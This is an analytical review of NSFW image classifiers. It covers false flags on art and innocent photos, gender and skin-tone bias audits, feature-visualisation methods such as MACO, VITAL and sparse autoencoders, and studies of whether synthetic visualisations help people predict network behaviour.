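
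White says he has no intuition of why these arrangements of shapes produce such scores. He could find out more without access to the filters' weights. Since a print contains a limited number of shapes, he could delete them one at a time, then recolour them or move them apart, and submit each version. This would show whether the three filters share a cue, such as a curve whose removal lowers all three scores, or whether each score depends on a different shape. The test might take a few hundred queries, fewer than the search that made the print.

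It is uncertain whether people see only abstract shapes. Hertzmann (2019), in *Aesthetics of Neural Network Art*, calls another print in the series, *Pitch Dream*, pure abstraction, but adds that the images feel "oddly pornographic". He suggests that such drawings work because classifiers learn to tell one kind of photograph from another but never learn to tell photographs from drawings, so strokes can carry the distinguishing cues without looking realistic. Some of those cues may also affect human viewers. However, Hertzmann knew what the prints were for, and White's student survey covered only his ImageNet drawings. A survey that mixed the flagged prints with rejected designs from the same search would show whether people can tell them apart.

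The effect has lasted for years. Le Random's *Crimson Dream*, a catalogue entry for another work in the series, states that five years later Google still rated the image likely "Adult" and very likely "Racy". In an interview with Meier in *Synthetic Abstractions*, seven or eight years after the work by his own estimate, White says that Google's image search still blurs several of the pictures, although the effect has weakened. He knows how to target the filter but not what in its training data makes the shapes trigger it, and he cannot say whether they depict a man, a woman or any nudity at all.

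The blurred search results are weaker evidence than the catalogue's test, because a search engine may also use the text around a picture, and pages about this series are full of words such as "pornography" and "NSFW". The rating for *Crimson Dream* came from Google's image-analysis service. Neither source reports how many prints in the series no longer trigger the filter, so they don't show how much of the original effect survives.

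### Fifty innocent photographs

Website users will seldom upload anything like White's artificial prints, but they might well upload a photograph of an elbow that looks like something indecent. *Does AI have a dirty mind, too?*, a blog post by Migdał and a colleague, describes a test of fifty such pictures. The colleague spent two or three hours picking them by hand, mainly from a website of optical illusions and a Reddit forum for innocent pictures that look indecent. Migdał and the colleague then ran them through the first eight public detectors they could find, including those of Clarifai, Google, Microsoft and Sightengine.

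The detectors' scores were not comparable, so the pictures were ranked from 1 to 50 for each detector, and each picture's eight ranks were combined by taking their median. Suppose a picture ranks 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 20, 35 and 48. Its median is 7, halfway between 6 and 8, so it comes near the top of the combined list even though three detectors ranked it 20th or lower. The median is a sensible way to combine eight rankings, but it hides the disagreement between them. Ranks also don't show how many pictures a detector would block, because a detector that scored every picture close to zero would still rank one of them first.

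The detectors disagreed considerably. Most, but not all, flagged a well-known birthday photograph, and only some flagged a picture of a bathing woman. They reached no consensus on a photograph of a hallway that looks indecent at first glance. Migdał reports "high divergences between the models" but gives no statistic for them. The post links to a spreadsheet of all 400 results, which readers could use to calculate how closely any two detectors' rankings match.

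Migdał found that the smaller or more abstract the suspicious element in a picture, the less likely the detectors were to mistake it for nudity. That fits the idea that large, body-like shapes can raise the score by themselves. But the sample contains only pictures that had already misled people. A fair comparison would add ordinary photographs of hallways, elbows and armpits to check whether the detectors respond to the illusion or to bare skin and warm colours, which many such pictures contain.

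One of the pictures combines a woman's figure with the reflection of what is presumably a man's nipple. It shows why a classifier can't identify nudity from shape alone. Many platforms allow male nipples and forbid female ones, though the two look much the same. To apply that rule, a classifier has to use the rest of the body, and if it misjudges the person's sex, it also misjudges whether the image contains nudity.

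### Nudes in art

Artists have complained about such filters for years. ELLIS Alicante's *Art Censorship on Social Media* mentions that Facebook has blocked paintings by Rubens and ancient Roman statues. In *Exposed or Erased*, Riccio, Hofmann and Oliver (2024) interviewed 14 visual artists about the professional, emotional and financial consequences of having their work removed online. Neither source can show how much of this is due to a classifier, because platforms combine automatic scores with human moderators and their own rules.

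*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) measured the errors of three publicly available classifiers: NudeNet, OpenNSFW2 (the port of Yahoo's model) and Private Detector (from the dating app Bumble). The test images were 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had removed, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. The study treated every artwork as safe, so any flagged artwork counted as an error.

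| Share of images flagged | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks removed by platforms | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Pornographic images | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Yahoo's open_nsfw model flagged more than a third of the WikiArt nudes, over four times as many as either of the others. Private Detector did best on art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is simply more permissive. NudeNet's results are harder to explain this way, because it caught slightly more pornography than open_nsfw and flagged far fewer paintings. A classifier of this general type can evidently separate art from pornography better than open_nsfw does.

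Five of the 143 removed artworks and 81 of the 3,173 WikiArt nudes were flagged by all three classifiers. If the classifiers' verdicts on the WikiArt nudes were unrelated, all three would be expected to flag about 7 of them (0.080 × 0.358 × 0.074 × 3,173). The actual number is about twelve times that, so something in those 81 pictures affected all three classifiers. For the removed artworks, the same calculation gives about 5, which matches the number observed. The verdicts on that set were still somewhat related, since all three classifiers passed 55 works where chance would give about 38, but there is no sign of a cue that leads all three to flag the same works.

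The three classifiers also may not have learned their shared cues independently. NudeNet's developers first trained it on 160,000 images labelled by Yahoo's classifier, so it probably learned to reproduce some of that classifier's decisions. OpenNSFW2 also began with ImageNet training. Two classifiers with a shared origin may therefore agree because both make the same mistake.

Riccio and colleagues found that the removed artworks that all three classifiers flagged were no more explicit than those that all three passed. The flagged works tended to show the body near the centre, with fewer objects and artistic elements around it, but five pictures are too few to establish this. The differences between artists in the WikiArt results are a somewhat firmer clue. All three classifiers flagged 11 of Zinaida Serebriakova's 53 paintings, but only 3 of Amedeo Modigliani's 54. Serebriakova painted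 fairly naturalistic bodies, while Modigliani stretched and simplified them, which agrees with Migdał's observation about abstract shapes.

Riccio and colleagues fine-tuned the classifiers on WikiArt nudes and pornography to see whether they could do better. All three then correctly classified more than 95 per cent of new images from those sources, but they passed only about 60 per cent of the removed artworks. Private Detector's pass rate on those artworks fell from 78.5 per cent before fine-tuning to 57.9 per cent after it. Riccio and colleagues suggest that the picture alone may not contain enough information to separate art from pornography.

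Another possible explanation is that the classifier learned to separate the two sets of training images by detecting brushwork, since WikiArt consists largely of paintings and the Reddit images were presumably almost all photographs. That shortcut would fail on about two thirds of the removed artworks, which are photographs or photorealistic drawings. Adding artistic photographs to the fine-tuning data would show which explanation is right.

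### Errors by gender and skin tone

Nudity classifiers wrongly flag some groups of people more often than others. Birhane and Prabhu's *Large image datasets* (2020) calculated an average NSFW score for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found the highest scores in classes that mostly show young women. The bikini class averaged 0.859. It is unclear how much of that score was due to the women and how much to their clothing, particularly as the score included a category called "sexy".

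*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) reports a more direct test. It measured how often three classifiers flagged photographs of people from two public collections, Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) and MSCOCO, treating all the photographs as safe. NSFW-CNN is a convolutional network. The other two classifiers use CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. CLIP-classifier adds a small trained network to CLIP, and CLIP-distance compares each picture with 17 undisclosed phrases or concepts. The audit included about 11,100 GCC images and 11,600 MSCOCO images with gender labels, which were based on how annotators perceived the people shown.

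| Safe images flagged | Women, GCC | Men, GCC | Women, MSCOCO | Men, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

CLIP-classifier flagged women in GCC 28 times as often as men, but only about six times as often in MSCOCO, which shows more everyday scenes. Part of the GCC gap may therefore come from the photographs, if GCC's pictures of women include more swimwear or posing than its pictures of men. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Leu and colleagues found that the flagged images mostly showed women playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. Many of the few flagged men had features that people associate with femininity. Matching photographs of women and men by clothing and pose would give a better estimate of how much the classifier itself contributes.

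For comparison, Leu and colleagues also tested 11,685 pictures without people. NSFW-CNN flagged 10 of them, which is 0.09 per cent, not the 0.397 per cent printed in the paper. By the counts, it flagged MSCOCO photographs about five times as often as pictures without people, although the paper describes the two rates as similar.

All three classifiers also flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. In GCC, CLIP-classifier's rates were 8.4 and 1.9 per cent. Leu and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is weaker, because the collections contain about eight times as many images of lighter-skinned people. NSFW-CNN's rate of 0.095 per cent for darker skin in GCC represents one image out of 1,048. The comparison also does not control for gender, so some of the difference could arise if the lighter-skinned group included a larger share of women. The results by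 age are even less certain, because the paper's text and table differ on which group CLIP-classifier flagged most.

The gender gap does not appear in every test. CLIP-distance showed almost none on MSCOCO. In Riccio and colleagues' test on WikiArt, NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes more often than male ones, but Yahoo's open_nsfw flagged 35.0 per cent of the female nudes and 35.7 per cent of the male ones. That test used paintings of naked people, so it doesn't show that open_nsfw treats clothed women and men equally.

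Leu and colleagues used heat maps to look for the cause. For all three classifiers, the maps often highlighted women's faces. In one photograph of a woman beside a man wearing much less, CLIP-classifier's score depended mainly on the woman's face. Pictures of hands and of people eating also produced false alarms. Only CLIP-distance flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts, so a suggestive shape was enough to trigger it.

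Even when a map highlights a face, the score could depend on make-up, long hair, an open mouth or just a close-up view. Compton's finding about red lips is consistent with this, but nobody has shown that the three classifiers in the audit also respond to red lips.

The audit measured only false alarms, because Leu and colleagues had no reliable collection of NSFW images and had ethical concerns about downloading one. Without knowing how much pornography the classifiers missed, we can't tell whether a high rate of false alarms partly reflects a strict threshold. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) checked a similar tool, a detector of exposed body parts, by hand and found that it missed 21 per cent on one set of images and 25 per cent on another.

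Such errors also affect research that uses these classifiers to measure images. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) ran an NSFW detector on computer-generated pictures of people to compare how often it flagged women and men of different races. If the detector flags clothed women more readily than clothed men, some of the measured difference will come from the detector rather than the pictures. Human labels for a sample of pictures from each group would show how much of the difference is due to the detector.

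## Transformer and CLIP-based classifiers

Goh synthesised his pictures from a convolutional network, but many newer filters are vision transformers or small networks that take their input from CLIP. Anybody with the weights could repeat his experiment on these designs, but the pictures might not be readable. The generator network that Goh used gave worse results the more a classifier's design differed from CaffeNet's, and hand-designed priors such as jitter and blurring tend to fail on transformers. Researchers have since built image priors for modern networks, but they tested them on networks trained on general photographs, so we can only predict how well these priors would work on nudity classifiers.

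### Two newer designs

A *vision transformer* cuts the picture into square patches, such as 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer then updates every token with a weighted mix of information from all the others, using weights computed from the picture itself. A patch can therefore draw on the opposite corner of the picture from the first layer on, while a convolutional filter in an early layer covers only a small neighbourhood. In many versions, an extra token collects information about the whole picture, and a final layer turns it into one logit per category. The stock-image company Freepik publishes an NSFW detector with about 86.4 million parameters, more than fourteen times as many as open_nsfw. A Python package of the same name, *NSFW Image Detector*, describes its model, presumably the same one, as a vision transformer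 from the EVA family. Hugging Face, which hosts Freepik's detector, also lists an NSFW classifier by Falconsai among its vision transformers, apparently with 45.7 million downloads. For such a model, the optimiser would maximise the logit of an explicit category or, to study an inner unit, a single number in one of the tokens.

The other design adds a small classifier to CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. CLIP's image network, often a vision transformer, turns a picture into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and the small classifier turns the embedding into a score. The safety classifier of LAION, which publishes large image collections, works this way. Schuhmann (2022), in *CLIP based NSFW Detector*, describes a lightweight model that takes an embedding of 768 numbers and estimates a value between 0 and 1. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*,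 the company's version passes the embedding through layers of 64, 512 and 256 units to a single output. If $c(x)$ is the embedding of picture $x$ and $g$ is the small classifier up to its logit, the optimiser would maximise $z(x) = g(c(x))$ by sending the gradient back through the small classifier and CLIP's image network to the pixels.

This classifier has no separate "safe" unit. Its single logit corresponds to the difference between the two logits in open_nsfw, so there would be no question of whether two units are independent, as there was with Goh's. Minimising $z$ would produce the counterpart of the landscapes.

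The CLIP-based design also makes it easier to tell which parts of the model the NSFW labels affected. Yahoo's engineers fine-tuned every layer of open_nsfw, so any unit in it may have changed. Schuhmann's classifier learned from finished CLIP embeddings, so CLIP itself did not change. A picture of a CLIP unit therefore contains no information about what the labellers considered pornographic. All of that information is in the small classifier, which has about 214,000 weights in NVIDIA's version, not counting input normalisation.

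Schuhmann also offers the training embeddings for download, with a warning that people did not check all the labels. Yahoo released nothing comparable. Although the embeddings are not photographs, a researcher can compare them with the embeddings of known photographs. If minimising $z$ produced hills and streams, the researcher could count how many of the safe training examples lie close to embeddings of landscapes. This is the kind of check that would test Goh's explanation of his own landscapes.

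### How much to borrow from photographs

The newer priors differ mainly in how much they take from real photographs. The more they take, the harder it is to tell which parts of a visualisation came from the classifier.

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) started from the Fourier method, which builds an image from waves. They found that it fails on modern networks, no matter how many random shifts and rotations are added. Averaged over 1,000 classes, its images for a vision transformer had far more energy in high-frequency waves than photographs do. Older networks such as VGG did not have this problem.

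Each wave in an image has a strength, called its magnitude, and a position, called its phase. MACO, the method that Fel and colleagues propose, fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and lets the optimiser change only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathrm{E}_\tau\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\varphi$ is the list of phases, $r$ is the list of fixed magnitudes, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves up into an image, and $\tau$ is a random crop with a little added noise. There is no penalty term because the image cannot acquire extra fine ripples.

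Changing only the phases can still produce very different shapes. For example, a row of pixels with brightness $\sin t + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3t$ contains a broad bar with a nearly flat top, about 0.67 high in the middle. Shifting the second wave by half a cycle keeps the magnitudes the same but gives $\sin t - \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3t$, which has a narrow spike 1.33 high.

Fel and colleagues used MACO and the older Fourier method to make pictures of 500 ImageNet classes from each of three networks, then tested the pictures on six other classifiers. For a standard vision transformer, the classifiers correctly labelled 48 to 84 per cent of the MACO pictures and 25 to 62 per cent of the Fourier ones. The improvement was larger for a residual network, the same type of network as open_nsfw. Each classifier recognised at least 82 per cent of that network's MACO pictures and at most 64 per cent of its Fourier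 ones.

The readable pictures did not activate the network most. When Fel and colleagues removed the cropping and noise for another transformer, the average logit rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the pictures looked less like photographs. They also warn that a picture may have to depart from the magnitudes of natural images to reveal a misleading cue. For a nudity classifier, the mosaic pattern that censors put over bodies could be such a cue. A regular grid concentrates its energy in a few waves, but MACO would hold those waves at their ordinary strength.

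*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes the picture until the activations inside the network have the same spread of values as they have for a set of reference images, rather than maximising an activation. For a class, the references are photographs of that class, and for an inner unit they are the image patches that activate it most.

VITAL compares the two spreads by sorting each channel's activations. Suppose an eye-detecting channel has activations of 9, 8, 0 and 7 at four positions in the synthesised picture, and the sorted values for the reference photographs average 0, 1, 2 and 9. VITAL matches the values by rank, so the targets become 9, 2, 0 and 1. The mean squared difference is (0 + 36 + 0 + 36)/4 = 18. Reducing it removes two of the three eyes, which is why VITAL largely avoids the repeated fragments that gradient ascent produces. The optimiser can still put the remaining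 eye anywhere.

An inner unit's reference patches may also share content unrelated to the unit, such as grass behind animals' ears. For inner units, Görgün and colleagues therefore use an attribution method to estimate each activation's relevance to the unit, and multiply the activation by that estimate before comparing the spreads.

For one large vision transformer, CLIP put 68 per cent of VITAL's pictures in the right ImageNet class, compared with 65 per cent of real photographs and 4 per cent of MACO's pictures. In a user study, 58 participants rated how well a picture matched a class name, rated how well pictures of inner units matched the patches that activate them, and described pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. In the last one, the median similarity between the descriptions and the hidden class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other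 methods.

Much of this success follows from the method itself, because VITAL builds its picture of an inner unit to match the image patches that activate the unit most, and participants then judged how well the picture matched patches of that kind. People could also name a class correctly from details that the network hardly uses.

The reference photographs for an NSFW classifier would be pornographic, so the picture would probably look pornographic even if the classifier relied mostly on website logos. Running VITAL on a copy of the classifier with random weights would show how much of the picture comes from the references. Görgün and colleagues list CLIP-based transformers, the kind LAION's classifier is built on, as future work.

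### Sampling from a diffusion model

A *diffusion model* is a network that produces a realistic picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) use one as a prior. Their method, EnergyDPS, looks for typical pictures that activate a feature and gives up the search for the single best one. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the diffusion model produces picture $x$, and $s(x)$ is the feature's activation, the method draws pictures with probability

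$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much the activation counts. Of all the ways to reach a given average activation, this one changes the diffusion model's probabilities least. In an invented example, a diffusion model draws only three kinds of picture:

| Picture | Activation | Probability at $\beta=0$ | at $\beta=1$ | at $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 0 | 90% | 42.6% | 2.5% |
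| Beach | 2 | 9% | 31.5% | 13.8% |
| Nude | 4 | 1% | 25.9% | 83.7% |

With a large $\beta$, nearly every picture would be the one with the highest activation, much as in ordinary activation maximisation. In practice, the program estimates the finished picture at each step, computes the gradient of the feature's activation for that estimate, and moves the unfinished picture slightly along that gradient.

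Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO on 100 features of DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision model. They used a convolutional version that they call ResNeXt Large, and adjusted each method to reach a similar activation. Four people and two language models then scored sets of four pictures from 1 to 4 for how clearly the pictures shared a meaning, without knowing which method had made them. The human average was 2.92 for EnergyDPS and 1.92 for MACO, and EnergyDPS also scored higher with both language models.

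In another demonstration, they also pushed the pictures towards a text description while holding the feature's activation roughly steady, between 16.1 and 17.7 across four pictures. The content still changed greatly. This suggests caution, because a high activation leaves much of a picture undetermined, and the prior, or any other push, fills in the rest.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior of natural images may miss unnatural patterns that a network responds to. Pornography raises a more basic problem because the formula multiplies by $p(x)$, so an image that the diffusion model gives zero probability still has zero probability however strongly it activates the feature. Developers often filter explicit images out of training collections, and NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* documentation recommends the LAION design for this purpose. A diffusion model trained on such a collection might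 be nearly unable to generate the kind of images the classifier removed, and EnergyDPS might then return swimwear and beaches for a feature that responds mainly to explicit nudity.

### Units with several meanings

Even with a perfect prior, the picture of a unit will not be clear if the unit responds to unrelated things, like Olah and colleagues' unit for cats, foxes and cars. Suppose a unit in a nudity classifier responds to skin with strength $f_1$ and to sand with strength $f_2$. If its activation is $f_1 + f_2$, gradient ascent raises both and the picture is a blend. If its activation is $\max(f_1, f_2)$, gradient ascent raises only whichever is larger at the start, and the picture shows only skin or only sand. A unit like this might explain why Goh's deserts scored so high, but a single picture of it could easily leave out the sand.

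Zhou and colleagues attribute such units to *superposition*, in which a network stores several concepts in the same neurons. A layer can then represent more features than it has units, because each feature corresponds to a *direction*, a pattern of activations across the layer's units. For example, a layer with two units might represent skin as (1, 0), sand as (0, 1) and fabric as (0.7, 0.7). The first unit then responds to skin and, less strongly, to fabric.

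The simplest remedy is to generate several pictures of the same unit and reward differences between them, as Olah and colleagues did. This could reveal the sand, but the experimenter has to guess how many pictures are enough. EnergyDPS gets variety without that reward because each run starts from different noise. Both methods leave the meanings mixed in one unit.

An experimenter can instead visualise a direction, which is a chosen pattern $v$ of activations in a layer, by maximising $v \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the list of the layer's activations. A single unit is the special case in which $v$ has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. Similarly, Fel and colleagues used a program called CRAFT to break a ResNet-50's activations down into a small number of recurring patterns, then used MACO to synthesise a picture for each one.

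The first layer of NVIDIA's version of the LAION classifier computes 64 weighted sums of the (normalised) embedding, which give a natural set of directions to visualise. The later layers receive only these sums, so anything that raises or lowers the NSFW score must act through them. Making one or more pictures for each sum would therefore cover everything that the NSFW training could have used, though some sums may mix several meanings.

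*Sparse autoencoders* try to separate the meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a set of features, of which only a few are active for any one picture, and then reconstructs the activations from those features. If $A$ stands for the original activations, $\hat{A}$ for the reconstruction and $Z$ for the feature values, training minimises

$$\lVert A - \hat{A} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert Z \rVert_1$$

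The last term adds up the sizes of the feature values, so it favours explanations that need few features. In the example with two units, the activations (0.7, 0.7) could come from fabric with a value of 1, or from skin and sand with values of 0.7 each. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $1.4\lambda$ for the second, so training favours fabric.

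### Editing a feature to test it

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) combined sparse autoencoders with activation maximisation, then tested the result by changing the network. Flovik worked mainly with ResNet-18, a small residual network fine-tuned to recognise ten classes, including churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on the 512 numbers that enter the network's last layer and picked out the features that were most active on average for each class.

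Flovik ran gradient ascent on a feature's value to see what the feature responds to, adding length and total-variation penalties and small random shifts and rotations. For the main golf-ball feature, noise turned into circles and then into objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture. Heat maps on real photographs showed where each feature was active.

Flovik then edited the weights of the last layer. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight from activation $j$ to class $i$, and $c_j$ is the amount that the chosen feature contributes to activation $j$, the edited weight is

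$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\cdot\max\big(0,\ 1 \pm \alpha\,|c_j|\big)$$

The minus sign suppresses the feature, the plus sign strengthens it, and $\alpha$ sets by how much. When $c_j = 0.5$, suppressing the feature with $\alpha = 1$ halves the weight, and with $\alpha = 2$ reduces it to zero. If the feature contributes nothing to an activation, that activation's weights stay the same.

Suppressing the main church feature reduced the network's accuracy on churches almost to zero and had little effect on the other classes. In a photograph of both a church and a golf ball, doing so changed the network's answer from "church" to "golf ball". Flovik had chosen the feature because it was the most active one in pictures of churches, which makes the result less impressive. Two other editing methods, one of which does not use the autoencoder, suppressed the class about as well.

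The more revealing test involved suppressing a feature that was active for towers, in photographs of both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. This made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected its recognition of churches, even though anyone who saw a picture of the feature would expect it to matter for churches. Flovik attributes the small effect on churches to their other recognisable features, such as stained glass. The network also became slightly better at recognising chainsaws, so the tower feature had apparently counted against that class.

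A synthesised image shows what activates a feature, but it could not have provided either result. The edit measures how much the network's outputs depend on that feature, for which classes, and in which direction.

The edit scales every weight attached to an activation, so it also weakens other features that share the activation. Some of the effect on petrol pumps could therefore come from those features rather than the tower. Retraining the autoencoder can also change the features, although Flovik found that the effects of suppressing a class stayed much the same.

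Flovik repeated the class-suppression edits on a vision transformer with similar success, but their strength was harder to predict. A simple formula estimates the $\alpha$ needed to bring a class's logit to zero, leaving aside a constant, by dividing the logit by the sum of its parts, each first multiplied by $|c_j|$. If the logit consists of a part of 4 with $|c_j| = 0.5$ and a part of 2 with $|c_j| = 0.25$, the estimate is 6/2.5 = 2.4. But the first part reaches zero at $\alpha = 2$ and cannot fall further, so the logit does not reach zero until $\alpha = 4$. The condition that makes the formula accurate held for most of the ResNet-18 samples but failed for most of the transformer's.

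The same procedure could test Compton's claim that red lips count towards pornography in a nudity classifier. The LAION classifier would suit this test because its small network can rescore stored embeddings without running CLIP again. A researcher could train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings and look for a feature whose pictures show red lips. They could then subtract that feature's contribution from the embeddings of a few thousand ordinary portraits and explicit photographs, and compare the scores before and after. If the portraits' scores fell and the explicit photographs stayed above the threshold, the feature would be a source of false alarms and would not be needed to detect the explicit photographs. If neither set of scores changed, the feature would be part of what CLIP detects but would have no effect on the NSFW score.

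## Whether the pictures help people predict a network's behaviour

If Goh's pictures explain open_nsfw, someone who has studied them should be better at guessing whether the network will flag a photograph of a dune. Psychologists and computer scientists have run tests of this kind on networks trained on general photographs, not on pornography classifiers. In most of the tests, people choose between two images, so random guessing scores 50 per cent.

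### Choosing the image that a unit prefers

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people could predict what activates single channels of InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an ImageNet classifier. In each trial, a participant saw two new photographs, one that activated the channel strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the first kind. In two of the three conditions, participants also saw nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. These were synthetic pictures made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method in one condition and real ImageNet photographs in the other. The third condition had no reference images.

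Ten people familiar with such networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with synthetic pictures and in 92 per cent with real photographs. Without reference images they did little better than chance. They were also more confident with the photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline, and the result surprised them.

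Raw percentages make the gap look smaller than it is, because guessing alone earns half the marks. Suppose a participant knows the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest. The expected accuracy is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2a - 1$$

Under this simple model, participants knew the answer in 64 per cent of trials with synthetic pictures and 84 per cent of trials with photographs.

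A second experiment used 80 channels, added people with no experience of neural networks, and varied the number of reference images. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the basic comparison online, with 130 people in each condition (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021).

| Experiment | Participants | Synthetic pictures | Real photographs |
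|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Second, nine strong and nine weak references | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| Second, one strong reference only | 23 | 64% | 73% |
| Online repeat | 260 | 65% | 84% |

Photographs helped people more than synthetic pictures did in every comparison. Experts did no better than laypeople, so a lack of training doesn't explain the weaker results with synthetic pictures. A bad choice of channels doesn't explain them either. Borowski and colleagues included some channels that looked especially easy to interpret, mostly from Olah and colleagues' own selection, but these gave only slightly better results than channels picked at random, and the difference was not statistically significant.

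In the row with a single reference image, participants answered correctly in 64 per cent of trials, which means they knew the answer in little more than a quarter of them and guessed in the rest. This supports Offert's advice to look at many images of a feature.

The test may favour photographs, since the images to be judged were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how a network treats natural images. That is a fair answer for a website's filter, which mainly receives photographs, but the test does not show whether photographs would also be the better guide to artificial images such as White's screen prints, which do not resemble anything in ImageNet.

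Synthetic pictures activate their channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs do. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation once a picture activated its channel as strongly as a photograph, but the resulting pictures had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Synthetic pictures therefore become readable only at activations far above those that photographs produce.

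### Predicting the effect of covering a patch

A participant can choose the right photograph without knowing what the unit responds to. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually show their faces too, so someone who thinks an eye detector is a face detector will still answer correctly most of the time. Synthetic pictures are supposed to help people tell the two apart, because they should contain only what raises the activation.

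The 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues tested that claim. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Each square covered about 16 per cent of the image. One square sat where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it left the activation highest. Someone who knows that a unit detects eyes should choose the copy with the eyes uncovered.

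The network was again InceptionV1, with 18 units from nine layers. Fifty online participants took part in each of five conditions:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic pictures | 67% |
| Real photographs, alone, partly blurred or mixed with synthetic pictures | 66 to 67% |

The study's abstract gives 68 per cent for synthetic pictures. Every kind of reference image gave a small but statistically significant improvement, and the synthetic pictures had no significant advantage over the others.

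People scored 60 per cent without reference images because the photographs themselves contain clues. Someone who always chose the copy that left the main object more visible would have scored about 63 per cent, as would someone who always chose the copy whose square covered the more uniform area. People who saw the synthetic pictures therefore scored about four percentage points higher than they would have by following either crude rule. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, also took it and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

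Photographs no longer outperformed synthetic pictures in this task. All the conditions with references, including photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, scored almost the same. It seems more likely that the task limited how much any of them could help than that synthetic pictures are relatively better at showing causes. A square of fixed size may cover both an eye and half the face, so knowing which of the two matters would not help. Participants also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

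All these experiments used the 2017 recipe, so a newer method might do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar covering task for MACO, which fixes the strengths of an image's waves. The experiment compared four conditions, including the 2017 recipe and a control without pictures, using data from 174 online participants. The odds of a correct choice depended significantly on both the condition and the network. The units came from the output layer, as do open_nsfw's two logits, so this experiment is closer to Goh's work than those on inner channels.

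Görgün and colleagues asked people to rate and describe pictures made by VITAL, a newer method. The ratings were good, but they and the descriptions measure how readable the pictures are, not whether they help anyone predict a network's responses.

### Other networks and less extreme photographs

Olah and colleagues had developed their recipe on InceptionV1, so that network should have suited the synthetic pictures. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended Borowski and colleagues' task to nine networks. The nine included ResNet-50 (the standard version of the design that Yahoo thinned down), two vision transformers and a ResNet from CLIP. More than 1,900 people took part online. For each network and kind of reference image, 63 participants passed the quality checks, and each completed 40 trials.

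Participants chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time on every network when they saw real photographs, but did worse with synthetic pictures on all seven networks where Zimmermann and colleagues tried them. The researchers did not try synthetic pictures on the two transformers because the usual method produced no coherent ones. The only published fix they considered added so much noise that it amounted to a random search for activating images.

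Larger networks and larger training collections brought no improvement. With synthetic pictures, more accurate classifiers even showed signs of being harder to understand. But training ResNet-50 to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input made its synthetic pictures significantly more useful, though photographs still worked far better.

In the main experiment, the two photographs to be judged came from the very top and bottom of a unit's activation range. For ResNet-50 and CLIP's ResNet, Zimmermann and colleagues also tried a slightly harder version, with photographs from the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more than 99% of images do. Accuracy fell sharply with real reference images and almost to chance with synthetic pictures.

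For a pornography filter, this is probably the most worrying result in the study. A website rarely needs help predicting how a filter will score an explicit close-up. The doubtful cases are swimmers, portraits and paintings, whose scores are less extreme. If inner units of open_nsfw behave like those of ResNet-50, synthetic pictures of them may give people very little help in predicting how the units respond to such images. However, the experiment did not test output units, and a nudity score may be easier to predict than the activation of an unnamed channel.

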